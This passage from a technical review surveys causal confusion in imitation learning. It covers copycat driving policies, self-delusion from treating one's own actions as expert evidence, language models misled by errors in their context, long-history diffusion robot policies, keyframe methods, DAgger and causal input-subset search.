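Chuang and colleagues also tested reliance on the history directly. At moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, they replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one, so that the history looked like that of a parked car. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 22.96% for the policy with weighted changepoints and 16.18% for the two-pathway policy. The test changes the cue while holding the causes nearly fixed, but a frozen history also makes the car in front look parked,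 and stopping behind a parked car is reasonable.

One of their control experiments complicates the explanation. When they trained the history pathway to predict the *previous* action, which should have supplied the cue they wanted to remove, the policy still completed 47.0 drives. Most of the improvement over 34.1 therefore seems to come from something else in the design, perhaps keeping the two pathways separate.

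### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

In the example of the copier and the reader, the last action improved prediction only because the policy read the road poorly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that arises when the expert knew something the policy cannot observe. This problem remains even if the policy makes the best possible use of everything it does observe.

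A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model that is trained on recordings of the expert but isn't told where the prize is learns that each box gets opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds the prize. Both are true of the recordings. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although its chance is one half. It treats its own guess as if an informed expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

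In symbols, let $\theta$ be what the expert knew, $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that treats its own action as the expert's updates its beliefs by the first formula below, when it should use the second:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken the action. It belongs in the calculation only if an expert took the action.

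The extra factor can outweigh the actual evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the policy plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the policy also treats its own choice as evidence for machine 3, which multiplies those odds by $0.6/0.1=6$. Its estimate of the probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should fall to about 0.08.

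Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each formula. With the first formula, one run settled on the best machine, another settled on a wrong one almost immediately, and the third mostly played a different wrong one. With the second formula, all three runs played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds.

Ortega and colleagues note that this bias remains however much data there is and however flexible the model, because the recorded actions do reflect what the expert knew. Fitting the recordings more closely only brings a network closer to the self-deluding predictor. An expert can correct the bias during training by stating the right action to take after the policy's own choices, but Ortega and colleagues wrote that correcting it from recordings alone was an open problem.

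This matters less in practice when the policy's observations reveal what the expert knew, because the two formulas then give nearly the same answer. A driver's reasons for braking, for example, are often visible to the camera. Ortega and colleagues chose the slot machines as a toy case to make the effect plain.

### Errors in a language model's own context

A language model also produces its output one piece at a time, and its earlier output becomes part of its input. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked again.

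Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To isolate the effect of past errors, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

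Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone was no longer a problem, but their accuracy still fell as the errors increased. The exceptions were Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete tasks and not just to continue text, or because each turn began without the reasoning from earlier turns. Dropping older turns from the context also helped a model without such reasoning.

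The models made new errors more often, as if the errors already in the context were evidence that more should follow. This resembles the copycat problem only loosely, because the models did not repeat their last answer. It is closer to the example of the slot-machine player than to that of the car at the traffic light.

Language models can also repeat themselves more literally. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small language-model agents that repeat a tool call right after it fails. It cites Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that a sentence becomes more likely to recur the more often it appears in the context. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained models to correct errors planted in chains of reasoning. The models often repeated a mistake even after identifying it.

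It is less clear how much this matters in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% resembled the effect they describe, but they admit that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. A record of past mistakes can also help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error went on to recover from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type.

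If agents simply copied their histories, replacing the mistakes in a history with correct actions should improve what the agent does next. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using two recent models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They paused each task after an agent had entered a wrong value. When they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of the next few entries that were correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the error in the history and added a note with the correction, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. The note and the rewriting differ in several ways, including who appears to be speaking, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.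 But the rewritten history contained the correct value as the agent's own entry, and an agent that simply copied its history would have used it.

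## The view that too little data and poor design cause the harm

The copycat experiments suggest that a long history is risky in itself, because it reveals what the expert just did. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this conclusion is premature because earlier studies rarely varied the number of demonstrations, the network architecture and the kind of task. A longer history gives the network a larger input, and with too few demonstrations the network fits the recordings well but handles objects badly. On this view, more demonstrations or a better-suited network would fix the problem without hiding the past from the policy.

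They tested this on diffusion policies. Like the policies in Cowling's experiments, these produce actions by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise to the expert's actions and teaches a network to predict that noise from the observations and the noisy actions. Each prediction covers a short sequence of actions.

### Five tasks at three data scales

Agarwal and colleagues trained close to 200 policies, nearly all of them on five simulated tasks. Three need only a short history. In push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In square, it places a square piece on a peg, and in lift, it picks up an object. The other two need memory. In push-and-return, a block starts in one of two places, and the robot must push it to the center, withdraw to a neutral position, and push the block back to where it started. Grasp-and-return is similar, but the robot picks up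 a brick.

For each task, the researchers trained policies on the usual number of demonstrations for such work, half as many, and twice as many. They tested each policy in 200 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations | Longest history | Effect of a long history with the fewest demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Success fell |
| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Success fell |
| Lift | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No drop |
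| Push-and-return | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Success fell |
| Grasp-and-return | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Success rose |

On push-T and square, the performance gap between policies with short and long histories shrank as the researchers added demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations of square, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Even with the middle-sized set of demonstrations, a long-history policy that used 20 observations and an image encoder taken from a short-history policy succeeded in 188 of 200 trials on push-T and 175 of 200 on square.

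In the push-and-return task, a policy with a short history can only guess which way to push the block back. Even so, with 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones. With 48 or 96 demonstrations, success rose as the history grew longer, so doubling the data was enough to make longer histories helpful instead of harmful.

Agarwal and colleagues think grasping needed so little data because it tolerates mistakes. In the grasp-and-return demonstrations, the gripper always touched the brick at its center. The trained policies missed the center by 12 to 14 millimetres on average and still succeeded, whereas pushing a block leaves less room for error.

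Performance also depended on the architecture. The results above come from a U-Net, a convolutional network that removes the noise. It used cross-attention, which keeps the features from each time step separate and lets the network weigh them. A more common version, FiLM, joins the features from all time steps into one long vector. The two did about equally well with short histories, but cross-attention did better with long histories and little data. FiLM networks also grow with the history, from about 89 million parameters to 235 million, so the researchers repeated the comparison with networks of equal size and found the same result. A third design, a diffusion transformer, often failed, and on push-and-return it failed almost completely, even though the researchers had enlarged it and let it take more denoising steps.

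The three designs did about equally well on a real robot that had to move exactly two scoops of marshmallows into a bowl and then signal completion. Plain policies with 92 past observations achieved high success after 100 demonstrations. Mark and colleagues had used 250 demonstrations of a similar task, but their plain long-history policy succeeded in only 25% of trials. The robots and setups differed, so the comparison can't show which choice caused the difference in success.

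Later work from the same MIT group includes a case in which long histories performed best. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained a simulated robot to screw a leg into a table top. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best policies used 12 to 20 observations and succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two. The difference is small for 500 test runs per policy. In two real-world tasks, success peaked at eight observations and declined at twelve. In one of them, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate was 75% with two observations, 90% with eight and 75% with twelve. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra data that longer histories require, although with 20 trials per setting, success rates could vary a lot by chance.

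They also describe robots that stop moving because their history is too *short*. People pause during demonstrations to line up a part, and a policy that receives only two images cannot determine how long the robot has been waiting, so the robot may wait until time runs out. A longer history would help in this case. A robot that fails to start has not necessarily learned to copy its own past actions.

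*Short-to-Long Distillation* also reports that, with enough training data, a longer history can replace long sequences of planned actions without loss of performance.

### Failures of handling, not of memory

To find out why long histories hurt performance, Agarwal and colleagues compared many saved versions of FiLM policies trained on 50 demonstrations of the square task. As the history grew longer, training loss, held-out loss and success rate all fell. They interpret the lower training loss as a sign of overfitting. They think the lower held-out loss suggests that the policies' own errors led them into situations the expert never visited.

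Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in policies that copied: they predicted better but performed worse. This fits a spurious cue at least as well as a shortage of data.

The losses may not be comparable, however. A diffusion policy's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\alpha_k\mathbf{a}+\sigma_k\epsilon,\;\mathbf{o},\;k)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is a sequence of expert actions, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation history, and $\alpha_k$ and $\sigma_k$ set the mixture of action and noise at level $k$. In these policies, $\mathbf{a}$ included past actions. With two observations, it covered 16 actions, of which about two were not in the future. With 20 observations, it covered 36, of which about 20 were not. Past actions are probably easier to recover from a history than future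 ones are to predict, so some of the fall in loss may only mean that the network had an easier job.

Agarwal and colleagues measured pushing and memory separately on the push-and-return task. They counted how often the robot moved the block to the center and back to either starting place, and then what share of those runs ended at the correct one. With 24 demonstrations, long-history policies often failed to complete the pushing, but when they completed it, they usually returned the block to the correct place. The researchers conclude that these policies failed because they had not learned to push, rather than because they had not learned to remember.

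This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out copying. A robot that repeats its last movement would also push badly, because pushing well requires changing direction whenever the block slips, but it could still remember which side the block came from.

### Training on short and long histories together

More demonstrations are expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried to make better use of a few. Their method, variable history training, picks a random context length at each training step and shows the policy only that many of the latest observations. Short histories are meant to teach the policy to handle objects without overfitting, while long ones are meant to let it use memory where memory helps.

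They tried two schedules:

- One uses the full history in 80% of steps and a random shorter one in the rest.
- The other begins with the shortest history and adds longer ones during the first half of training, then switches to the 80% rule.

With the smallest datasets, the gradual schedule worked better, provided the policy also predicted only a few past actions. It raised success to 1.25 to 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task. The long-history policies then matched the best short-history ones on push-T, square and push-and-return. With the usual amount of data, the method did no harm, and the 80% schedule worked better.

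These gains required no new demonstrations. The 24 push-and-return recordings evidently contained enough information to learn better pushing than plain training had achieved, which supports the claim that poor design causes part of the harm. The experiment is less informative about what the plain policies had learned. A policy that must often act without the older observations cannot depend on them, so this training could help whether the plain policies had used those observations to memorise particular demonstrations or to follow a cue.

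### Policies that use the past too little

If policies with long histories fail because they copy their earlier actions, their actions should be too predictable from those earlier ones. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found the opposite in diffusion policies. They used the same kind of error ratio as Wen and colleagues, in which a value above 1 suggests copying. On three simulated tasks, the ratio was above 1 for regression policies, the older kind that outputs one best guess, but well below 1 for diffusion policies, whose actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's.

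Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, a method they call past-token prediction. Wen and colleagues did almost the reverse and hid the previous action. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Short histories contain two observations, and long ones normally contain 16. The last two tasks require the robot to remember where an object started.

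| Task | Diffusion, short | Diffusion, long | Diffusion, long, past predicted | Regression, short | Regression, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 |
| ALOHA | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 |
| Long Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 |

The regression results may be the best evidence against a general copycat explanation. Torne and colleagues measured predictability on three tasks (Square, Tool Hang and Transport). The regression policies showed the sign of copying on these tasks, yet a long history improved their success on Square and Tool Hang and did no harm on Transport. A long history severely reduced the success of the diffusion policies, even though they did not show the sign of copying.

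Past-token prediction brought the ratio close to the expert's and also raised success, which supports the diagnosis that the policy ignores its past. Low predictability alone does not prove this. A diffusion policy samples its actions, so it may start the task one way and switch to another a moment later, and a failing robot may move erratically for other reasons.

The two opposite remedies can both be right because the past plays different roles in different tasks. At a traffic light, a car's last action is no reason to repeat it, but when a robot has to return a block to its starting place, its earlier movements show where that place is. The demonstrations of several tasks also mixed different strategies, so in those tasks a robot has to remember which one it began.

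On four real-robot tasks, policies with past-token prediction averaged a 70% success rate, compared with 15% for short-history policies. Long-history policies without it scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. They missed their grasps and put objects down in the wrong place, much as the policies in push-and-return had failed at pushing.

Other groups have found smaller benefits from predicting past actions. Mark and colleagues saw clear gains on only two of their four real-world tasks. Agarwal and colleagues had all their plain policies predict past actions, and long histories still hurt performance when data were scarce. When they removed this prediction, success at long context lengths dropped on the square and push-and-return tasks with the usual amount of data, but changed little with half as much. They suspect that Torne and colleagues' plain policies did so badly because they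 used a diffusion transformer.

Torne and colleagues also let the robot sample several action sequences and carry out the one whose past actions best matched those it had already taken. In their tests, this added about five percentage points. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it, successes rose only from 175 to 176 out of 200 on square and from 188 to 190 on push-T.

### Does it help to freeze the image encoder?

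The research groups also disagree about freezing the image encoder. Torne and colleagues first trained the encoder as part of a policy that saw two images, then froze it and trained only the rest of the network on long histories. This let them compute each image's features once and store them. They regard freezing as a way to save time and memory, and report that it does not impair performance.

In one test, policies with and without stored features trained for two days. Those with stored features matched the others in 20% of the time and overtook them within 40%. A fixed time limit favors the method that trains faster, so this test does not show which would perform better after full training. On Push-T, a policy with a frozen encoder performed as well as one that had predicted past actions throughout its training.

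Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the encoder, besides saving time, raised the success of long-history policies, either by itself or together with past-token prediction, but not on push-and-return. Some of the improvement that Torne and colleagues credit to past-token prediction may therefore depend on the frozen encoder. Freezing cannot explain all of it, because the long-history policies that failed in Torne and colleagues' experiments also had frozen encoders.

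Mark and colleagues found the reverse. Freezing substantially reduced the success of their long-history policies, and they suggest that inflexible encoders contributed to the poor results in earlier work.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A short-history policy can do well on push-T and square, so its encoder has presumably learned to extract the information that matters for those tasks. Push-and-return and all of the tasks of Mark and colleagues require memory, and an encoder trained on short histories may never learn to extract what a long-history policy needs for them. But Torne and colleagues reached 98% and 93% on two memory tasks with a frozen encoder, so the need for memory cannot be the whole explanation.

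It is also unclear whether freezing the encoder works by preventing it from overfitting. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) examines a related problem in which diffusion policies trained for too long become less likely to succeed even once in ten attempts. Freezing the encoder partway through training did not stop the decline, which also appeared on five tasks where the policy received numbers describing the scene and had no image encoder. The paper attributes the decline to the part of the network that removes noise. Its experiments concern training length rather than history length, so they bear on the dispute only indirectly.

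### Nobody tested for a cue

Each success rate that Agarwal and colleagues report comes from one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. They also saved up to 13 versions of each policy during training, tested them all, and reported the best. This inflates every policy's reported success rate, especially when success varies a lot between versions. An engineer with a real robot can rarely run 200 trials on each version and may have to choose by held-out loss. Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of version was particularly important when the history was long.

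Agarwal and colleagues also trained each policy from scratch on a single task, so the results may not carry over to robots pretrained on many tasks. The simulated tests used the same kinds of scenes as the demonstrations, so they would not have revealed a cue like the compass in the windy maze, which fails only when the surroundings change.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that success with long histories depends heavily on data and design, but they did not measure what the failing policies relied on. None of the experiments added a spurious cue, or changed one while holding the causes fixed. Agarwal and colleagues also note that researchers have yet to test rigorously how far causal confusion occurs in diffusion policies.

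More data could even help by reducing a cue's advantage. In the earlier example of the copier and the reader, the driver changes action in 5% of images, so copying is most accurate only while the policy misreads the road more often than that. If more demonstrations reduced the misreadings from 10% to 4%, the most accurate policy would respond to the road instead. An engineer would see a long history do harm with few demonstrations but not with more, as in push-T and square, even though copying had caused the harm.

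## The view that the training data never cover the histories a policy will meet

Agarwal and colleagues found that doubling a small set of demonstrations could make a long history help a policy instead of hurting it. Mark and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step and demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them. A feature of the history that is accurate in every demonstration can therefore be wrong in most of the histories that the policy itself produces.

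If a robot makes ten grasp attempts, each of which succeeds or misses, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible histories. With twenty attempts there are over a million. A skilled operator who misses 5% of grasps will miss three or more times in about 1% of demonstrations, or roughly two in a set of 200. A policy that misses 30% of grasps will miss three or more times in 62% of its runs, so the training data contain very few examples like most of its runs. This doesn't matter if the network learned to register whether each grasp succeeded, but if it learned to treat ten gripper closures as ten grasped objects, it will stop too early.

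The large number of possible histories is weak evidence by itself that policies will fail on new ones, because the number of possible single images also far exceeds any dataset, and policies that see one image still handle new images. The argument also depends on the claim that networks trained on expert histories learn features that hold only for expert histories. Mark and colleagues tested this claim.

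### Counting button presses

They built three simulated tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone. In one, it has to put exactly two lemons in a bowl and then press a button, but the lemons disappear once they are in the bowl. In another, it has to enter a four-digit password that changes from run to run. The most informative experiments used the third task, in which the robot enters the fixed password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose layout changes every time. To choose the next digit, the robot has to know how many it has already pressed. They trained a diffusion policy on 600 demonstrations, giving it the current observation and four earlier ones, one second apart.

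Mark and colleagues tested whether the policy encoded the number of presses by training a classifier to predict it from the network's internal features. They tried the classifier first on expert runs kept out of training and then on runs the policy produced. They also compared two versions of the policy, one that predicted the next 10 actions at a time and one that predicted the next 50. Such a sequence is called an action chunk.

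On expert runs, the classifier worked well for both versions. On the policies' own runs, its error was 7.2 times as high with short chunks, close to guessing, and 2.9 times as high with long ones. The paper's text describes these multiples as increases in error and a caption describes them as decreases, but long chunks did better on either reading. The policy with short chunks also entered the password much less accurately. Shortening the chunks made little difference to a policy that received the true count as an input, so the harm came through the history.

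A likely reason is that the next few actions follow from how the arm is already moving, while 50 actions may extend past the current press to the next button, which depends on the count. Predicting further ahead would then make copying less useful. A policy that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again did significantly better than one that learned to predict 10, so at least part of the gain came from what the network had learned, not from carrying out more actions between predictions.

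Mark and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining error directly. They trained the image encoder to predict the true number of presses as well as to help predict actions. The task requires knowing this number, so no auxiliary task could be more relevant.

The encoder became better at reading the count on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. Guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. The password score, which is the share of the seven presses that were correct, fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. With an uncertainty of 3.3 points on each figure, that drop is far too large to be chance. Even the higher score does not show much skill at the task, since four of the seven digits are 1 and a robot that only ever pressed 1 would score 57%.

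This is the most direct evidence so far that a better training score can deepen reliance on a cue. An encoder can predict the count more accurately by detecting that a button went down, or by using anything else that correlates with the count in expert runs. For example, experts rarely miss, so an arm that moves away from a button nearly always means that the count has gone up by one. Training rewards both kinds of feature equally, and a missed press can distinguish them where held-out expert runs cannot. In this experiment, the same network's estimate of the count improved on expert data and got worse in use.

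The evidence still has gaps. Accuracy at counting improved, but the paper does not report whether the policy also became better at predicting the expert's actions. Nobody identified the cue or changed it while holding the count fixed. And if Mark and colleagues tested each encoder on its own policy's runs, part of the fall may have occurred because a policy that presses many wrong buttons produces stranger histories, which would confuse any encoder more. Testing both encoders on the same runs would settle this.

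Mark and colleagues' experiment shows that a more accurate training signal doesn't help if its accuracy is measured only on expert histories. They also conclude that the bottleneck is coverage rather than the network's architecture or training objective. Their results don't fully support this, because longer chunks changed only what the network had to predict, yet made its features hold up better with the same demonstrations.

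Policies can also fail without an enormous number of possible histories. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task in which an agent starts at 0 and has to reach either −1 or +1 at step $L$. The agent sees the goal only once, at a random step. Ignoring differences in how the agent moved, there are only $2L$ histories, yet a policy given the full history succeeded less often as $L$ grew. Its success rate also appeared to level off as the researchers added demonstrations. They did not test what the policy relied on, so the result shows that long histories are hard to learn from, but not that a spurious cue caused the failures.

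### Keeping only the moments that matter

If a policy fails because it meets unfamiliar histories, one can shorten the histories until they become familiar. In the grasping example, the 1,024 sequences of hits and misses reduce to eleven possible numbers of successes, and every demonstration passes through most of these numbers on its way to the last one. Mark and colleagues do something similar with images. Their method, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy the current observation and a few keyframes, which are past images of important moments.

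A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, picks the keyframes. Once a second, the researchers ask Gemini 3 Pro a yes-or-no question such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. Writing $\phi(o_t)=1$ for "yes", the keyframes are the times

$$\mathcal{K}=\{t:\phi(o_t)=1\ \text{and}\ \phi(o_{t-1})=0\},$$

so that several "yes" answers in a row count as one event. The answers take three to five seconds to arrive. During training, the researchers therefore hide any keyframe from the last three seconds, to accustom the policy to the delay.

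They compared the method with three others on a real two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the puzzle, where it gives the average share of the task completed.

| Task | Current observation | Long history | Long history, past actions predicted | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
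| Swap two mugs | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Take apart and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Keyframes did best on every task, but the margins come from few trials. The 33.3% success rate on the drawer task is 6 successes in 18 trials, and only 2 of 18 puzzle runs with keyframes ended in complete success, the same number as when the policy predicted past actions.

On the marshmallow task, the robot running a long-history policy sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, and sometimes went back to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. It seemed to be replaying a demonstration regardless of what the cameras showed. Ordinary long-history policies had done better in simulation, and the researchers suspect this is because real recordings contain additional cues, such as changing backgrounds and sensor noise.

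The table also shows why predicting past actions helps on only some tasks. A robot pulls its arm back from a drawer both when the drawer is empty and when it has tried to grasp the keys and missed. The movement is the same in both cases, so learning to predict it teaches the network little about whether the keys are in the drawer.

Most of the keyframe policies' failures came from situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the keys inside a drawer, so the method reduces the coverage problem without removing it. The vision-language model also sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a handful of marshmallows, and the robot then pressed the finish button too soon. On the mug task, the delay hurt performance when the robot had to decide right after a grasp. Replacing the model's choices there with an image guaranteed to contain the needed information raised success from 60%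 to 70%. Training the keyframe policy on the drawer task took 12.8 hours, compared with 21.7 for the full history and 10.0 for the current observation alone.

A less obvious drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which events matter and write a question for each task. This brings in causal knowledge from outside the recordings, much as supplying a causal graph does. The method's success is good evidence that the long-history policies were using the wrong parts of the past, but it doesn't show that they could never have learned to use the right ones. On the mug task, the ordinary long-history policy first got worse as the researchers added demonstrations, then eventually caught up with the keyframe policy, which casts some doubt on the claim that no practical dataset can cover enough histories.

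Dashora and colleagues found that a policy can also overfit to the timing of its keyframes. In their own version of the method, which used a smaller vision-language model, the policy sometimes failed even when the keyframes were perfectly timed in both training and use. Shifting the keyframes by small random amounts during training raised its success rate, but larger shifts lowered it again. They think exact timing gives the policy too narrow a range of inputs, while very loose timing brings back the original coverage problem. Their alternative compresses the whole history into a short learned summary and uses the vision-language model only during training, to mark what the summary must contain. Averaged over three simulated tasks and one real one, it succeeded in 91.5% of runs, compared with 66.8% for their keyframe policy. It took about 50 milliseconds to plan each sequence of actions,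 while the keyframe policy took 200 to 300.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Both of these methods change what the policy receives, but it is also possible to change where the training data come from. A policy's small errors can lead it to situations that the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes further errors. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard name for this problem, covariate shift. The usual remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again with these answers added to its data.

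Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the copycat results, too, should be understood as covariate shift. De Haan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues had attributed the gap between held-out error and performance to a causal confound. Spencer and colleagues instead trace it to feedback, since a policy's actions determine its later observations. On this view, a learner needs to correct for the shift but not to work out which inputs are causes.

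The difficulty of the correction depends on the problem. In the easy regime, some policy available to the learner acts exactly as the expert does, and behavioral cloning finds it given enough data and a large enough network. In the hard regime, no available policy can match the expert, perhaps because the expert sees something the learner doesn't. Errors then compound, and the learner has to query an expert or practise in the environment. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* calls the regime between these two "Goldilocks" and proposes three new training losses for it. These losses assume that the learner can recover from a mistake in a single step, which the paper describes as often a very strong requirement.

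They also assume a bound on the density ratio, which is how often a situation arises under the learner divided by how often it arises under the expert. If the ratio is bounded, the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner does. A bound exists in the grasping example, because an operator who misses 5% of the time will eventually miss ten times in a row. But the policy misses six times as often, so its chance of ten misses in a row is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, times the operator's. Longer histories can therefore make the bound too large to be useful even while it still holds.

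Two of the earlier examples belong in the hard regime. The policy that copied the driver's last action misread the road in 10% of images, so it couldn't match the driver. Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine player lacks the expert's knowledge of which machine is best. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when a history helps a learner like the slot-machine player.

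Their version also has five machines, one of them right in each episode, but the win-or-loss signal after each play is sometimes wrong. One learner, like a cloned policy, used the formula that treats past actions as an expert's, and the other used the corrected formula. After 2,000 plays, the learner with the corrected formula matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The other learner either matched the expert or failed badly, and a small change in the settings could switch it between the two. When it failed, it picked a machine at random and stayed with it, so it was right in one episode out of five.

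The abruptness follows from the odds. Suppose the expert plays the right machine 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The first learner then multiplies the odds on whichever machine it plays by $0.9/0.025=36$. A loss divides those odds by 49 if the signal is wrong 2% of the time, but by only 32 if it is wrong 3% of the time. In the first case, losses outweigh the delusion and the learner moves on. In the second, it can lose at the same machine indefinitely and become more confident with each play. (Occasional false wins alter these figures a little but change neither outcome.)

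In this example, an expert who makes more mistakes is safer to imitate. If the expert plays the right machine only 60% of the time, the factor of 36 drops to 6, and a much less reliable signal can correct the learner. Swamy and colleagues saw this in their simulations and connect it to the density ratio, because an expert who makes more mistakes behaves more like the learner.

They also prove a general result. Let the gap be the average reward per step by which a learner falls short of the expert in a very long episode. For methods like DAgger and for cloning, respectively,

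$$\text{gap}\le \epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)\,H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{gap}\le \Sigma_{\text{off}}(\infty).$$

$\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the learner's error on its own runs late in the episode, and $H$ is the most return the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. $\Sigma_{\text{off}}(\infty)$ is the sum of a cloned policy's errors over the entire episode, so the second bound includes early mistakes that the first leaves out. For some problems the second bound is tight, so a policy whose error on expert histories shrinks to zero may still never match the expert. The first learner's guarantee holds only if the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and mistakes are recoverable.

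Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated robots. A HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. An Ant learned its target speed only at step 200. On both robots, cloned policies given the last five steps earned less reward than those given only the current one. With DAgger, the history caused no sharp drop in reward, and it eventually improved the policy's predictions of the expert's actions in the situations the policy had reached.

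Because of the theory, Swamy and colleagues doubt that remedies based on recordings alone, such as those of Wen and colleagues, have strong guarantees. Those remedies did raise performance in simulation, which the theory does not rule out.

### Hiding the cue, or showing where it fails

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to a policy's input and then tried to undo the damage this caused without changing the demonstrations. They had the learning algorithm determine by experiment which inputs the policy should ignore.

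A policy with $n$ inputs could rely on any of $2^n$ subsets of them, and training a separate network for each would take far too long. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to do the work of all of them. They write a subset as a list $G$ of ones and zeros, one for each input, and define

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),$$

where $X\odot G$ sets the inputs outside the subset to zero and $f_\phi$ is the network. Training draws a new random $G$ for every example, so the network learns to act as well as it can with whichever inputs it gets.

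The learner can use rewards to search for the right subset of inputs. It picks a subset, acts on it for one episode and records the return. It then fits a linear regression that weights each input by how well the episodes that used it went. It picks later subsets with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w,G\rangle$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which inputs are in the subset. With 30 inputs, the regression has only 30 weights to estimate, although there are over a billion possible subsets.

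On MountainCar and Hopper, the method recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes and identified exactly the true causes. GAIL needed about 1,500 practice runs to do as well on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a policy that had never seen the previous action, and on Enduro it recovered much of the difference. Other researchers had proposed a method for driving that randomly hides inputs during training, without any search. It helped less on MountainCar and Hopper, and it improved only UpNDown among the three Atari games.

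Running untested policies on a public road is unacceptable, so de Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert. They collected situations in which policies with different subsets disagreed most, asked the expert what to do there, and favored the subsets whose policies matched the answers. On MountainCar and Hopper, this again identified the true causes, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a similar reward. But GAIL ended with a higher reward than the question-based search on Hopper, and on the Atari games the questions did not help at all. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the game score.

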